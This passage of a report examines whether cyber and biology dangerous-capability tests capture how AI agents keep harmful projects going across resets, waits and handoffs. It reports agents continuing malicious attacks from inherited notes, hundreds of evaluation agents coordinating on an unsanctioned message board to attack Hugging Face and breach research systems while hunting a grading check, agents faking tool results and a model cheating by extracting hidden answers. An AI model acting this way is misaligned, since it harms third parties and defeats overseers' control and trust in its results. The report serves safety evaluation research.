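They then built 100 simulated security challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. These results show that some agents will pursue a harmful project after being given a record of someone else's failed attempts. There was no matching set of runs without the record, so it isn't clear whether the record caused the behaviour.

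The lower rates for newer Anthropic models may also be misleading, because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test. Astra's result is hard to interpret because Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. When Järviniemi and colleagues published these findings in November, they were sharing the original transcripts with METR for an independent review.

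### The shared message board in the Hugging Face attack

A larger incident in the same month shows how a group of agents can keep a project going even when individual agents forget things or stop running. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit particular software flaws. Some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in an internal software repository. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

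These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Around 95% of the agents used an internal model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype the company never intended to release.

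The agents created their own handoffs. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger token budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent's reasoning shows that it used the file to skip a check the first agent had already made. It then coordinated the work of hundreds of other agents. This is unusually direct evidence of one agent taking over another's unfinished work, although the two had the same task and probably similar habits.

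The board also preserved information across resets. When the system reset an agent's working environment, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Agents recorded these resets automatically and tried to predict future ones. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate waited, announced a deadline for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and accepted the takeover.

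Other attempts at coordination went badly. METR describes an agent that gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then treated their silence as permission. Some agents accidentally impersonated others. The agents eventually began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

The agents' most consequential mistake was believing that a second check would examine how they had obtained their answers. They got this idea from the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI wasn't using that check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers, and METR concludes that they could have earned perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, the first agent passed this false belief on to its successor, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around the check. They attacked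 Hugging Face largely to find clues about it.

The board's history also shows how much persistence depends on agents continuing to run. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the repository, and by 8 July new agents had independently built another. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped at once, including those of all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity dropped sharply, even though the records remained. The loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason, because the agents had also failed to find what they wanted. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. After that, a new group found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

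*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as days of sustained, coordinated work. That seems fair, but much of the persistence came from the group rather than from any one agent, so a test of one agent in an empty environment would miss it. Few attackers could afford to run tens of thousands of agents, but a smaller group could use the same kind of shared record.

METR had strong evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. It estimates that these covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. But the transcripts were so long that AI agents did much of the analysis and made errors. Around 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents under investigation had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR says no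 undisclosed redactions affected its important conclusions.

Outside researchers have reproduced parts of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that couldn't finish a task asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The next step depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which an offline test couldn't recreate. The paper reports that another group, Gensee, reproduced part of that step with a live agent. The paper's own replication supports the account of how the agents began to cooperate, but it provides little evidence about how they kept going for days.

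### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

AI companies see only part of most harmful projects. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in GTG-1002. In the biological case where a platform sent sensitive requests to other models, much of the work would have been missing from Anthropic's records. A gap in Claude's activity could mean that the project had stopped, a person had taken over, or the operator was using a competitor's model.

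Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they aren't typical. A campaign that failed because the agent lost its notes would make a less interesting case study, but a careful operator might run one for months undetected. These biases work in opposite directions, and it's hard to tell which is larger. The reports don't count how often agents succeeded or failed at resuming a project, so we can't use them to estimate the loss from resets.

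It's usually impossible to separate the model's contribution from the operator's and the harness's. Anthropic assesses how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. That helps in judging harm, but it doesn't show whether the same model could have continued with poorer notes, or whether an older model could have managed with the same software. AISI's experiments with edited summaries come closer to separating these contributions, because they changed what the agent inherited while keeping the task and the model the same. But they measured whether agents would continue an attack, not whether they could complete one.

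*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) labels all its claims about the July incidents as preliminary and doesn't treat companies' reports as settled evidence of causes. METR's investigation has since strengthened the evidence for the account of the Hugging Face attack. The misuse cases have less outside support. Microsoft separately described one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026, which helps to confirm that the campaign happened, but not how the group's agents kept track of their work.

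The misuse cases also involved less capable models than the best available. The campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The agents in the July evaluations used stronger models with some safeguards switched off. Neither set of incidents shows what a determined operator could do with the best current model, a good harness and several uninterrupted months.

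## What do current dangerous-capability tests leave out?

Controlled tests avoid some of the problems with incident reports, because the assessor chooses the model, the harness and the budget, and sees failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the longest dangerous-capability tests, an agent now works against a simulated company network for a day or more, long enough for its context to be compacted many times. But the agent rarely has to wait for anyone, take over someone else's work, or return to a network that changed while it was away.

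### The Last Ones

AISI tests hacking ability in two main ways. Capture-the-flag tasks are component tests in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, the agent has to chain many steps across a whole simulated network, which is much closer to an end-to-end test.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. An earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so these estimates are fairly rough.

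The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22 steps.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

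Other models soon caught up with the April result. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

These averages are hard to interpret as evidence about persistence. The steps form a chain, so an agent that stops at step 17 may lack the skill for step 18 or may have lost something it learned at step 9, and the score is the same either way. Failing a range can also mislead about which skill an agent lacks. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

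### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to test whether models could find their own way through a network whose design security experts had reviewed. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

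Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The results, announced in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off:

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
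| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so none of its runs can have lasted more than four days.

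Zero Energy probably requires an agent to keep more project state than The Last Ones does. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. An agent that works this way for 42 hours has to keep track of which ideas it has ruled out and why. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so it must usually have kept its essential findings or recovered the ones it lost.

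The conditions were still easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, and no real users or cloud systems. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, so they started much as if someone had already broken in for them. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

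The test therefore shows that the models can get through a well-designed network in one long run, but not whether they could keep their access for three weeks while the company's staff went about their work.

### How token budgets change the results

AISI used to compare models with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. Larger budgets rarely helped earlier models, because they lost track of state, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly over long periods. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

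AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran newer and older models with compaction and much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that newer models made better use of the larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

This is indirect evidence that agents have become better at keeping state. An agent that forgot everything at each compaction would gain little from a budget large enough for many compactions, at least on tasks that build on earlier work. But AISI couldn't precisely separate the contributions of the model and the harness, and it had no matched runs without compaction. Longer runs also allow more guesses and more time to think, which could also explain some of the gain.

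*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The harness compacted the context when it passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among the models tested. Token budgets covered everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning, and ranged from 5 million for academic questions to 100 million for The Last Ones.

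They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks whose working environment persists through the run. That makes sense, because an agent that starts again has to redo whatever the previous attempt had already done. The result also suggests that an attacker can't easily replace a long project with many short attempts.

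Larger token budgets don't improve performance on every task. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that gains are strongest where agents can check their work, for example by running code, and may be weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. This matters for harmful projects that involve long waits, because an agent that has to wait three days for a result can't get it sooner by using another 50 million tokens.

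Engineers sometimes see coding agents declare a project finished too soon. The cyber tests may hide this failure because the software told the agent whether it had completed the task, so an agent that made this mistake would find out and could keep going. In a real project, it might stop unless the operator or harness checked the result.

### Tokens and human time

AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. It compared the two across 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, using the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each one. The relationship is roughly a power law:

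tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵏ

Here c is a constant and k lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions.

The last part of that rule looks high compared with the measured trend. Suppose an hour of work takes 3 million tokens. A 40-hour week would then take between 40 and 120 million, depending on k, and the three-week intrusion project would take between 85 and 360 million if it contained 120 hours of skilled work. A 40-hour week would reach a billion tokens only if an hour of work took at least 25 million. Some tasks may well take that many, as MirrorCode's billion-token budget suggests. But tasks vary a lot around the trend, so it is a poor guide to the token budget a particular project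 needs.

A fixed token budget restricts long projects most, because a cap that is ample for a one-hour task may stop a 20-hour one halfway through. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped every run at 10 million could have concluded that no current model could complete the attack.

Avoiding this mistake is fairly cheap for a single run. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's most expensive challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. The total grows quickly when an assessor repeats many tasks with many models, but a determined attacker only needs to pay for attempts on one target.

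### What a time horizon measures

Assessors often summarise an agent's abilities as a time horizon. METR's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. AISI prefers a success rate of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

To get such a figure, assessors first time people on some tasks and ask experts to estimate how long the rest would take. They then run the agent on all the tasks, fit a curve that relates its success rate to human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

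Estimates of how long a task a model can complete depend heavily on the token budget. For the most capable models in AISI's comparison, the estimated 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The measured trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

The 14-hour figure is close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. When AISI described its short cyber tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took an estimated 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. AISI wrote then that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The later estimate is probably a sign that the tests have become too easy for the models.

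METR has a similar problem with software tasks. METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. The model had cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Counting these attempts as successes would have raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts would have left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

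METR published this estimate in June, before the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so current agents may exceed it.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep a project going. Even a horizon of 270 hours would refer to how long the work takes people, and an agent might complete that work in a single run. An agent with a horizon of several weeks could still fail to notice the expired quote in the boiler project.

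### How many times does a long run refill the context?

A simple calculation shows how much a large token budget tests the handling of context. Suppose the agent starts with an empty context, every call to the model adds 2,000 tokens, and the model rereads the whole context each time. The first call processes 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, the third 6,000 and so on. After 65 calls, the context holds 130,000 tokens, and the total processed is:

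2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 65) = 2,000 × 65 × 66 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.3 million tokens

A budget of 100 million tokens therefore fills the context about 23 times. Each time, the agent adds only 130,000 tokens of new text, so the whole run contains about 3 million. The other 97 million come from rereading. The same assumptions give the following results for other budgets:

| Token budget | Times the context fills | Where the budget appears |
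|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | It never fills; the run ends at about 98,000 tokens | AISI's comparison of time horizons across models |
| 10 million | 2.3 | McFadyen and colleagues' mathematics tests |
| 30 million | 7 | The smallest budget with which a model finished The Last Ones |
| 50 million | 12 | AISI's harder capture-the-flag tasks |
| 100 million | 23 | The Last Ones |

The first row shows that, with these numbers, an agent on the small budget never goes through a compaction, so its score can't reflect any loss from one. Raising the budget gives the agent more time and also begins to test whether it can continue after its context has been summarised.

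The number of refills depends on how much text each call adds. A 100-million-token budget allows about six refills if each call adds 500 tokens, and about 57 if each adds 5,000. The size of the summary left after each compaction matters less. If the summary takes up 10,000 tokens, the next refill needs 60 calls instead of 65 and still uses about 4.3 million tokens.

The results from The Last Ones also give a rough lower limit for the survival model used earlier. The newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. If every failure came from a compaction, which is the least favourable assumption, the average chance of surviving one compaction, including any repair, would be about 98% with 23 compactions per run and about 93% with only seven. The true figure is probably higher, because some runs must have failed for other reasons, such as a step that was too hard. Ten runs are too few for a precise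 estimate, but they suggest that compaction is not a serious barrier for strong models in this kind of work.

This result doesn't carry over to the 30 session boundaries in the simulated intrusion, because compaction is a milder interruption than a full reset, a long wait or a change of operator.

### Waiting, handing over and facing a defender

A range usually responds quickly to an agent's commands, so the agent doesn't have to wait until Monday for an employee to return or decide how long to wait for a reply to a request. GPT-6 Astra worked on Zero Energy for 42.6 hours, but a harness that couldn't restart an agent after a four-day wait could have produced the same result.

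Handoffs seem to happen in tests mainly by accident. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. RAND is concerned that real attackers could do the same where an organisation has only partly repaired a compromised system. The case also shows that an agent can take over from a different model without notes. The agents in AISI's July incident did something similar with accounts and files left on the internet.

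Such cases don't replace a proper handoff test, because the second agent inherited an advantage but nobody asked it to respect the first agent's limits or meet its commitments.

A range also changes little during a test, whereas a real company's staff change passwords, replace computers and install updates during a three-week project. Testing on a static range can't show whether an agent trusts outdated records, as agents often did in the memory studies. An agent may even score higher by not checking whether its records are still correct, since checking uses up tokens.

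Defenders make the problem harder because they respond to what the agent does. The Last Ones does not penalize the agent for actions that would trigger a security alert, so an agent that forgets an approach failed and tries it again loses only some of its budget.

AISI and RAND both want tests with active defenders, which would be harder for an agent but wouldn't necessarily test persistence. A security team could detect and remove an intruder within an hour, before the agent's context had filled. To learn how an agent keeps a project going under pressure, an assessor would need both a defender and enough time for the agent's earlier knowledge to go out of date.

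Adding more challenges to a test doesn't fill these gaps either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used three sets of cyber tests. In one of them, FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is strong evidence of progress across a wide range of problems, but because the challenges are separate, it doesn't show that an agent could carry the results of one into the next.

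### When people carry the project

Biology tests can last much longer because laboratory work takes time, but the participants in the longest ones are people who use a model as an adviser.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which was preregistered. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a virology project. The researchers randomly assigned some of them access to language models, while a control group had only the internet.

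Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of people without them completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that access to a model raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none.

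The study included real delays, failed attempts and results that had to guide the next day's work, but the participants handled all of this themselves. They remembered what they had tried, so they could ask a model a new question without relying on it to remember the last one. A model with no memory between sessions could have been almost as useful to them as one with an excellent memory.

This design is right for a threat model in which a novice uses a model for advice. It provides very little evidence about an agent that plans the experiments, keeps the records and tells a person what to do each morning. The agent would then be responsible for remembering results and failures, and its ability to do so could affect whether the person succeeds. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the small difference between the groups is weak evidence about current models.

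### Comparing the tests

The table compares the main tests by the interruptions they contain. Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business described earlier, shows that some of the missing conditions are practical to simulate, although it isn't a dangerous-capability test.

| Test | Context resets | Waits | Handoffs | Changing conditions | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens | Probably none | No | No | No | No |
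| The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens | Repeated compaction | No | No | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Probably repeated compaction | No | No | Very little, with no real users | Automated controls only |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | Depends on the harness | No | No | Little or none | No |
| MirrorCode | Compaction in long runs | No | No | No | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Likely, given the length of the runs | Simulated | No | Yes | No, though some suppliers are adversarial |
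| The 2025 biology trial | People remember the project | Real | Not between agents | Real laboratory results | No |

The most common interruption in these tests is compaction, which a harness can do automatically and with few resources. The tests include waits where the simulation can skip ahead or where people are doing the work. Almost none of the tests include handoffs, although handoffs played a part in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

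### What the newest system cards report

AI companies summarise their safety tests in a system card, which they publish with each major model. The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its cyber evaluations. These mainly test finding or exploiting flaws in software. Those skills are important for an attacker, but an agent can demonstrate them without resuming a project from an earlier session.

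OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, places the model at "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. According to Thesis9, one criterion for this level is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its Zero Energy results evidence that the Astra models can do this. The criterion concerns how much help the agent needs and how well defended the target is, so an agent can meet it in one continuous run.

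Tests that leave out persistence may still be enough for a decision about safeguards, since a model that can break into a hardened network in 15 hours is already dangerous, whether or not it could keep the attack going for three weeks. The omission matters more when a model fails such a test, or when the threat model involves an attacker who wants to stay inside a network rather than get in and leave.

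OpenAI's safeguards already take multiple sessions into account. For Astra, OpenAI says it improved the safeguards' ability to handle context across conversations and expanded the context its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. An attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking conversations has to carry the project's state between them, and the published capability tests show little about how well an agent could do this.

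## Should capability assessments model persistence?

Adding resets, waits and handoffs to a dangerous-capability test makes it slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. This is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision, such as which safeguards a model needs before release. The result could change that decision if the worry is an attacker who leaves an agent unattended for weeks, but probably not if the worry is a skilled team that already keeps good records.

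### What attackers need and what they can buy

Real campaigns depend on persistence. A test that ends before the first interruption leaves out a problem that groups such as GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 put effort into solving.

The attackers solved the problem of persistence largely with their own software and people. Their campaigns show that a project needs persistence, but the model doesn't have to provide it. This objection is strongest for well-organised groups. A lone attacker with little technical skill might not have been able to build GTG-1002's control software in 2025, so the model's own persistence could have mattered a great deal.

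By late 2026, products such as OpenAI's Dots supplied much of what the same attacker had been missing, so tests without memory are harder to defend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says evaluations should approximate the most that the attacker in the threat model could get out of a model, using the highest settings and best harnesses available. A harness that can't restart an agent after a two-day break is no longer among the best. The framework also applies to significant new features that make an earlier capability report inapplicable.

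OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, seem adequate for assessing Dots' skills in areas such as finding software flaws, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. The tests are less convincing for the ability to resume after four days and detect what has changed, because that depends on the model, its memory and its triggers working together, which a continuous run does not test.

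An attacker might avoid Dots because OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use. But Dots' basic design is easy to copy, since a schedule, a notes file and an inbox trigger are ordinary software.

### Component scores can err in either direction

Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and component tests show that a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing the project is:

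0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

This estimate leaves out the chance that the agent loses something essential between sessions. In the earlier rⁿ model, a project with a 98% chance of preserving everything at each boundary had about a 55% chance of surviving 30 boundaries. Including this risk lowers the estimate to 0.33 × 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

The estimate also leaves out what an agent can learn from failure. If the agent keeps a useful record of a failed attempt and gets one more try at each step, its chance of passing each step is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Its chance of completing all five steps is then 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82, before accounting for any loss of state.

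That calculation is generous, because it assumes that the retry is independent and also succeeds 80% of the time. Whatever defeated the first attempt may well defeat the second. The table therefore includes a middle case, in which the retry succeeds 40% of the time:

| Attempts at each step | No loss of state | State survives with probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| One retry, which succeeds 40% of the time | 0.53 | 0.29 |
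| One independent retry, which succeeds 80% of the time | 0.82 | 0.45 |

All six estimates come from the same component scores. If an assessor required stronger safeguards at a 50% chance of success, two of the six would trigger them.

With an independent retry at each step, the two errors cancel out when state has about a 40% chance of surviving the whole project, or about 97% per boundary over 30 boundaries. The simple estimate of 0.33 is too low if the agent's per-boundary rate is higher than that, and too high if it is lower. The memory studies imply rates on both sides of 97%, depending on the model and memory system, so they don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

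The gain from retries also depends on persistence. An agent that forgets why an attempt failed is likely to repeat it, as the web agents in *AMBER* did. Poor persistence can therefore end a project or waste a retry that might have saved it.

Other errors have nothing to do with memory. If the runs that pass one step tend to pass all the others, the chance of completing the project could be as high as 0.8. But the component scores may be too high for an agent that has to create the starting conditions for each step itself. An assessor who found a gap between component scores and an end-to-end result therefore couldn't attribute all of it to persistence.

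### Could a person supply the continuity instead?

A human operator can keep a project going with very little work, as GTG-1002's operators did. Briefing the agent for ten minutes at each of the simulated intrusion's 30 boundaries would take an operator five hours over three weeks, which would hardly hinder an attacker with one valuable target.

The time people spend briefing the agent is more of a problem at scale. Fifty such projects would require 250 hours of briefing in three weeks, which is slightly more than two people working full time. An agent that could brief itself would remove the need for this work.

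The operator also has to know what to put in the briefing. An expert can see that a failed attempt rules out a whole approach, while a novice may record only that it failed. The agent may understand the project better than the operator does, and then its own notes matter even if the operator is present every day.

When a person could easily keep a project going between an AI agent's sessions, assessors have a good reason to leave persistence out of some assessments, but they should check that the attacker in the threat model could provide that help.

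### Is it safe to assume that agents forget nothing?

Harnesses improve faster than tests do. Anthropic's engineers, for example, found that a new model made their context resets unnecessary. An assessor could spend months measuring how much agents lose from resets, then publish a figure for a harness that developers no longer use.

This problem affects every agent test to some extent, and OpenAI plans to reassess its evaluations as techniques change. The project itself is probably the most durable part of a persistence test. If the test used a simulated company whose staff change passwords while the agent is away, assessors could run it again with a better harness when the original became obsolete.

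An easier alternative is to assume perfect persistence. The assessor tests the individual steps and sets safeguards as if the agent would remember everything it needed. If the agent is forgetful, the safeguards will be stricter than necessary, but when the possible harm is catastrophic, that is usually better than making them too weak.

This approach is sensible for many release decisions, but multiplying component scores doesn't implement it. The figure of 0.33 is based on the assumption that nothing is lost, yet it is far below the 0.82 for an agent that also learns from its failures. To be cautious, assessors have to assume that the agent has perfect records and can use them to try again.

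Too much caution also causes problems. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. Stricter safeguards may be an easy choice if the danger is a pandemic, but the case is less clear if the danger is an ordinary intrusion and the same restrictions hinder defenders.

An assessor who treats every model as perfectly persistent also cannot tell when poor persistence stops being an obstacle, because a forgetful model and its much more reliable successor look the same. That matters to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare for unattended attacks.

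A developer also can't assume perfect persistence while relying on its absence for safety. One of OpenAI's possible safety arguments is that a model can't cause harm because it lacks "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". A developer making this argument needs to test whether agents can find their own ways to persist, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

### Delays and containment

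Long tests are hard to fit in before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which can make their assessments less rigorous. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before OpenAI published the model's system card, so a three-week test started then would have ended two weeks after publication.

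Tests during training could cause further delays. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If each set of documents had to include results from a three-week test, training could stop for weeks at a time.

Some tests can take longer than the release schedule allows, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every new model. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and uses slower "deep dives" to provide additional evidence. Long persistence tests would fit either arrangement. A result that comes too late to prevent a release can still lead the developer to add safeguards or restrict access.

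Containment is a more serious concern. Dangerous-capability tests often switch off safeguards, so a long test can give a capable agent many hours to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping in each hour it works. Its chance of escaping would be about 1.5% over 15 hours and 11% over 120 hours.

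The risk that an agent escapes its test environment depends more on how many hours it works than on how many days the project lasts, because it can't look for a way out while the harness has paused it. A project with long waits might involve less working time than a continuous run on a difficult cyber range. Programs or accounts the agent leaves behind can remain a risk while it waits, so the environment has to stay secure throughout.

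Monitoring also costs more when an agent is working than when it is waiting for a reply, because a waiting agent produces no tokens to check. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

Short tests aren't a safe alternative to long ones. Both of the large incidents in July arose during evaluations that lasted days, not weeks. Anyone who can't contain a long test should also be cautious about running a short one with the same model and network access.

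### Ruling a capability in or out

One successful run can show that a capability exists, but to rule a capability out, an assessor has to argue that the model would also fail with other prompts, better harnesses, larger budgets and more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, because a system may do much better in real use than in a test. OpenAI also treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

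Even many failed runs leave considerable uncertainty about whether an agent can complete a project. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a project would fail all of ten independent runs about 60% of the time. An attacker who ran fifty such projects would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Successes also need careful interpretation. An agent may succeed because a test has an accidental shortcut or because a person gave it useful information. The success shows that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but the assessor still has to ask whether a real attacker could reproduce them.

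OpenAI reached two different conclusions about Astra's cyber capability. In August, it said that it could not "rule out" Critical capability, based on preliminary evaluations. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data may have included some of the answers, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws.

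OpenAI didn't describe a multi-day campaign, and its assessment didn't require one. A model can reach the Critical level without meeting the end-to-end criterion described earlier if it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. Most of the published evidence concerned this second criterion, which doesn't require an agent to resume a project. A persistence test would have mattered more if Astra had fallen short of that criterion.

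What a failed test proves depends heavily on the agent's memory:

| Result | With poor memory | With strong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Strong evidence that the model can complete the project, since better memory would usually help | Shows what the model and memory can do together; the attacker would need similar memory |
| Failure | Shows that this combination failed within its budget | Better evidence that something other than memory is the obstacle |

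Suppose an agent with a poor running summary fails the simulated intrusion because it forgets an early finding. An assessor can't conclude that the model is incapable of the project, because an attacker could give it a searchable log or better notes. If the agent still fails with complete and accurate records, the assessor has a much stronger reason to think that it lacks another necessary skill. Even this inference isn't certain, because better memory doesn't always help, as GPT-5.6 Luna's results in *XferAgent* showed.

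An agent's failure on a test with poor memory is more informative when the developer controls the harness. If a company runs an agent only in its own system, with fixed memory and no way to write data elsewhere, a test in that system is direct evidence of how the agent will perform there. The result doesn't apply to customers who can add their own memory, and it is out of date once the company improves the system.

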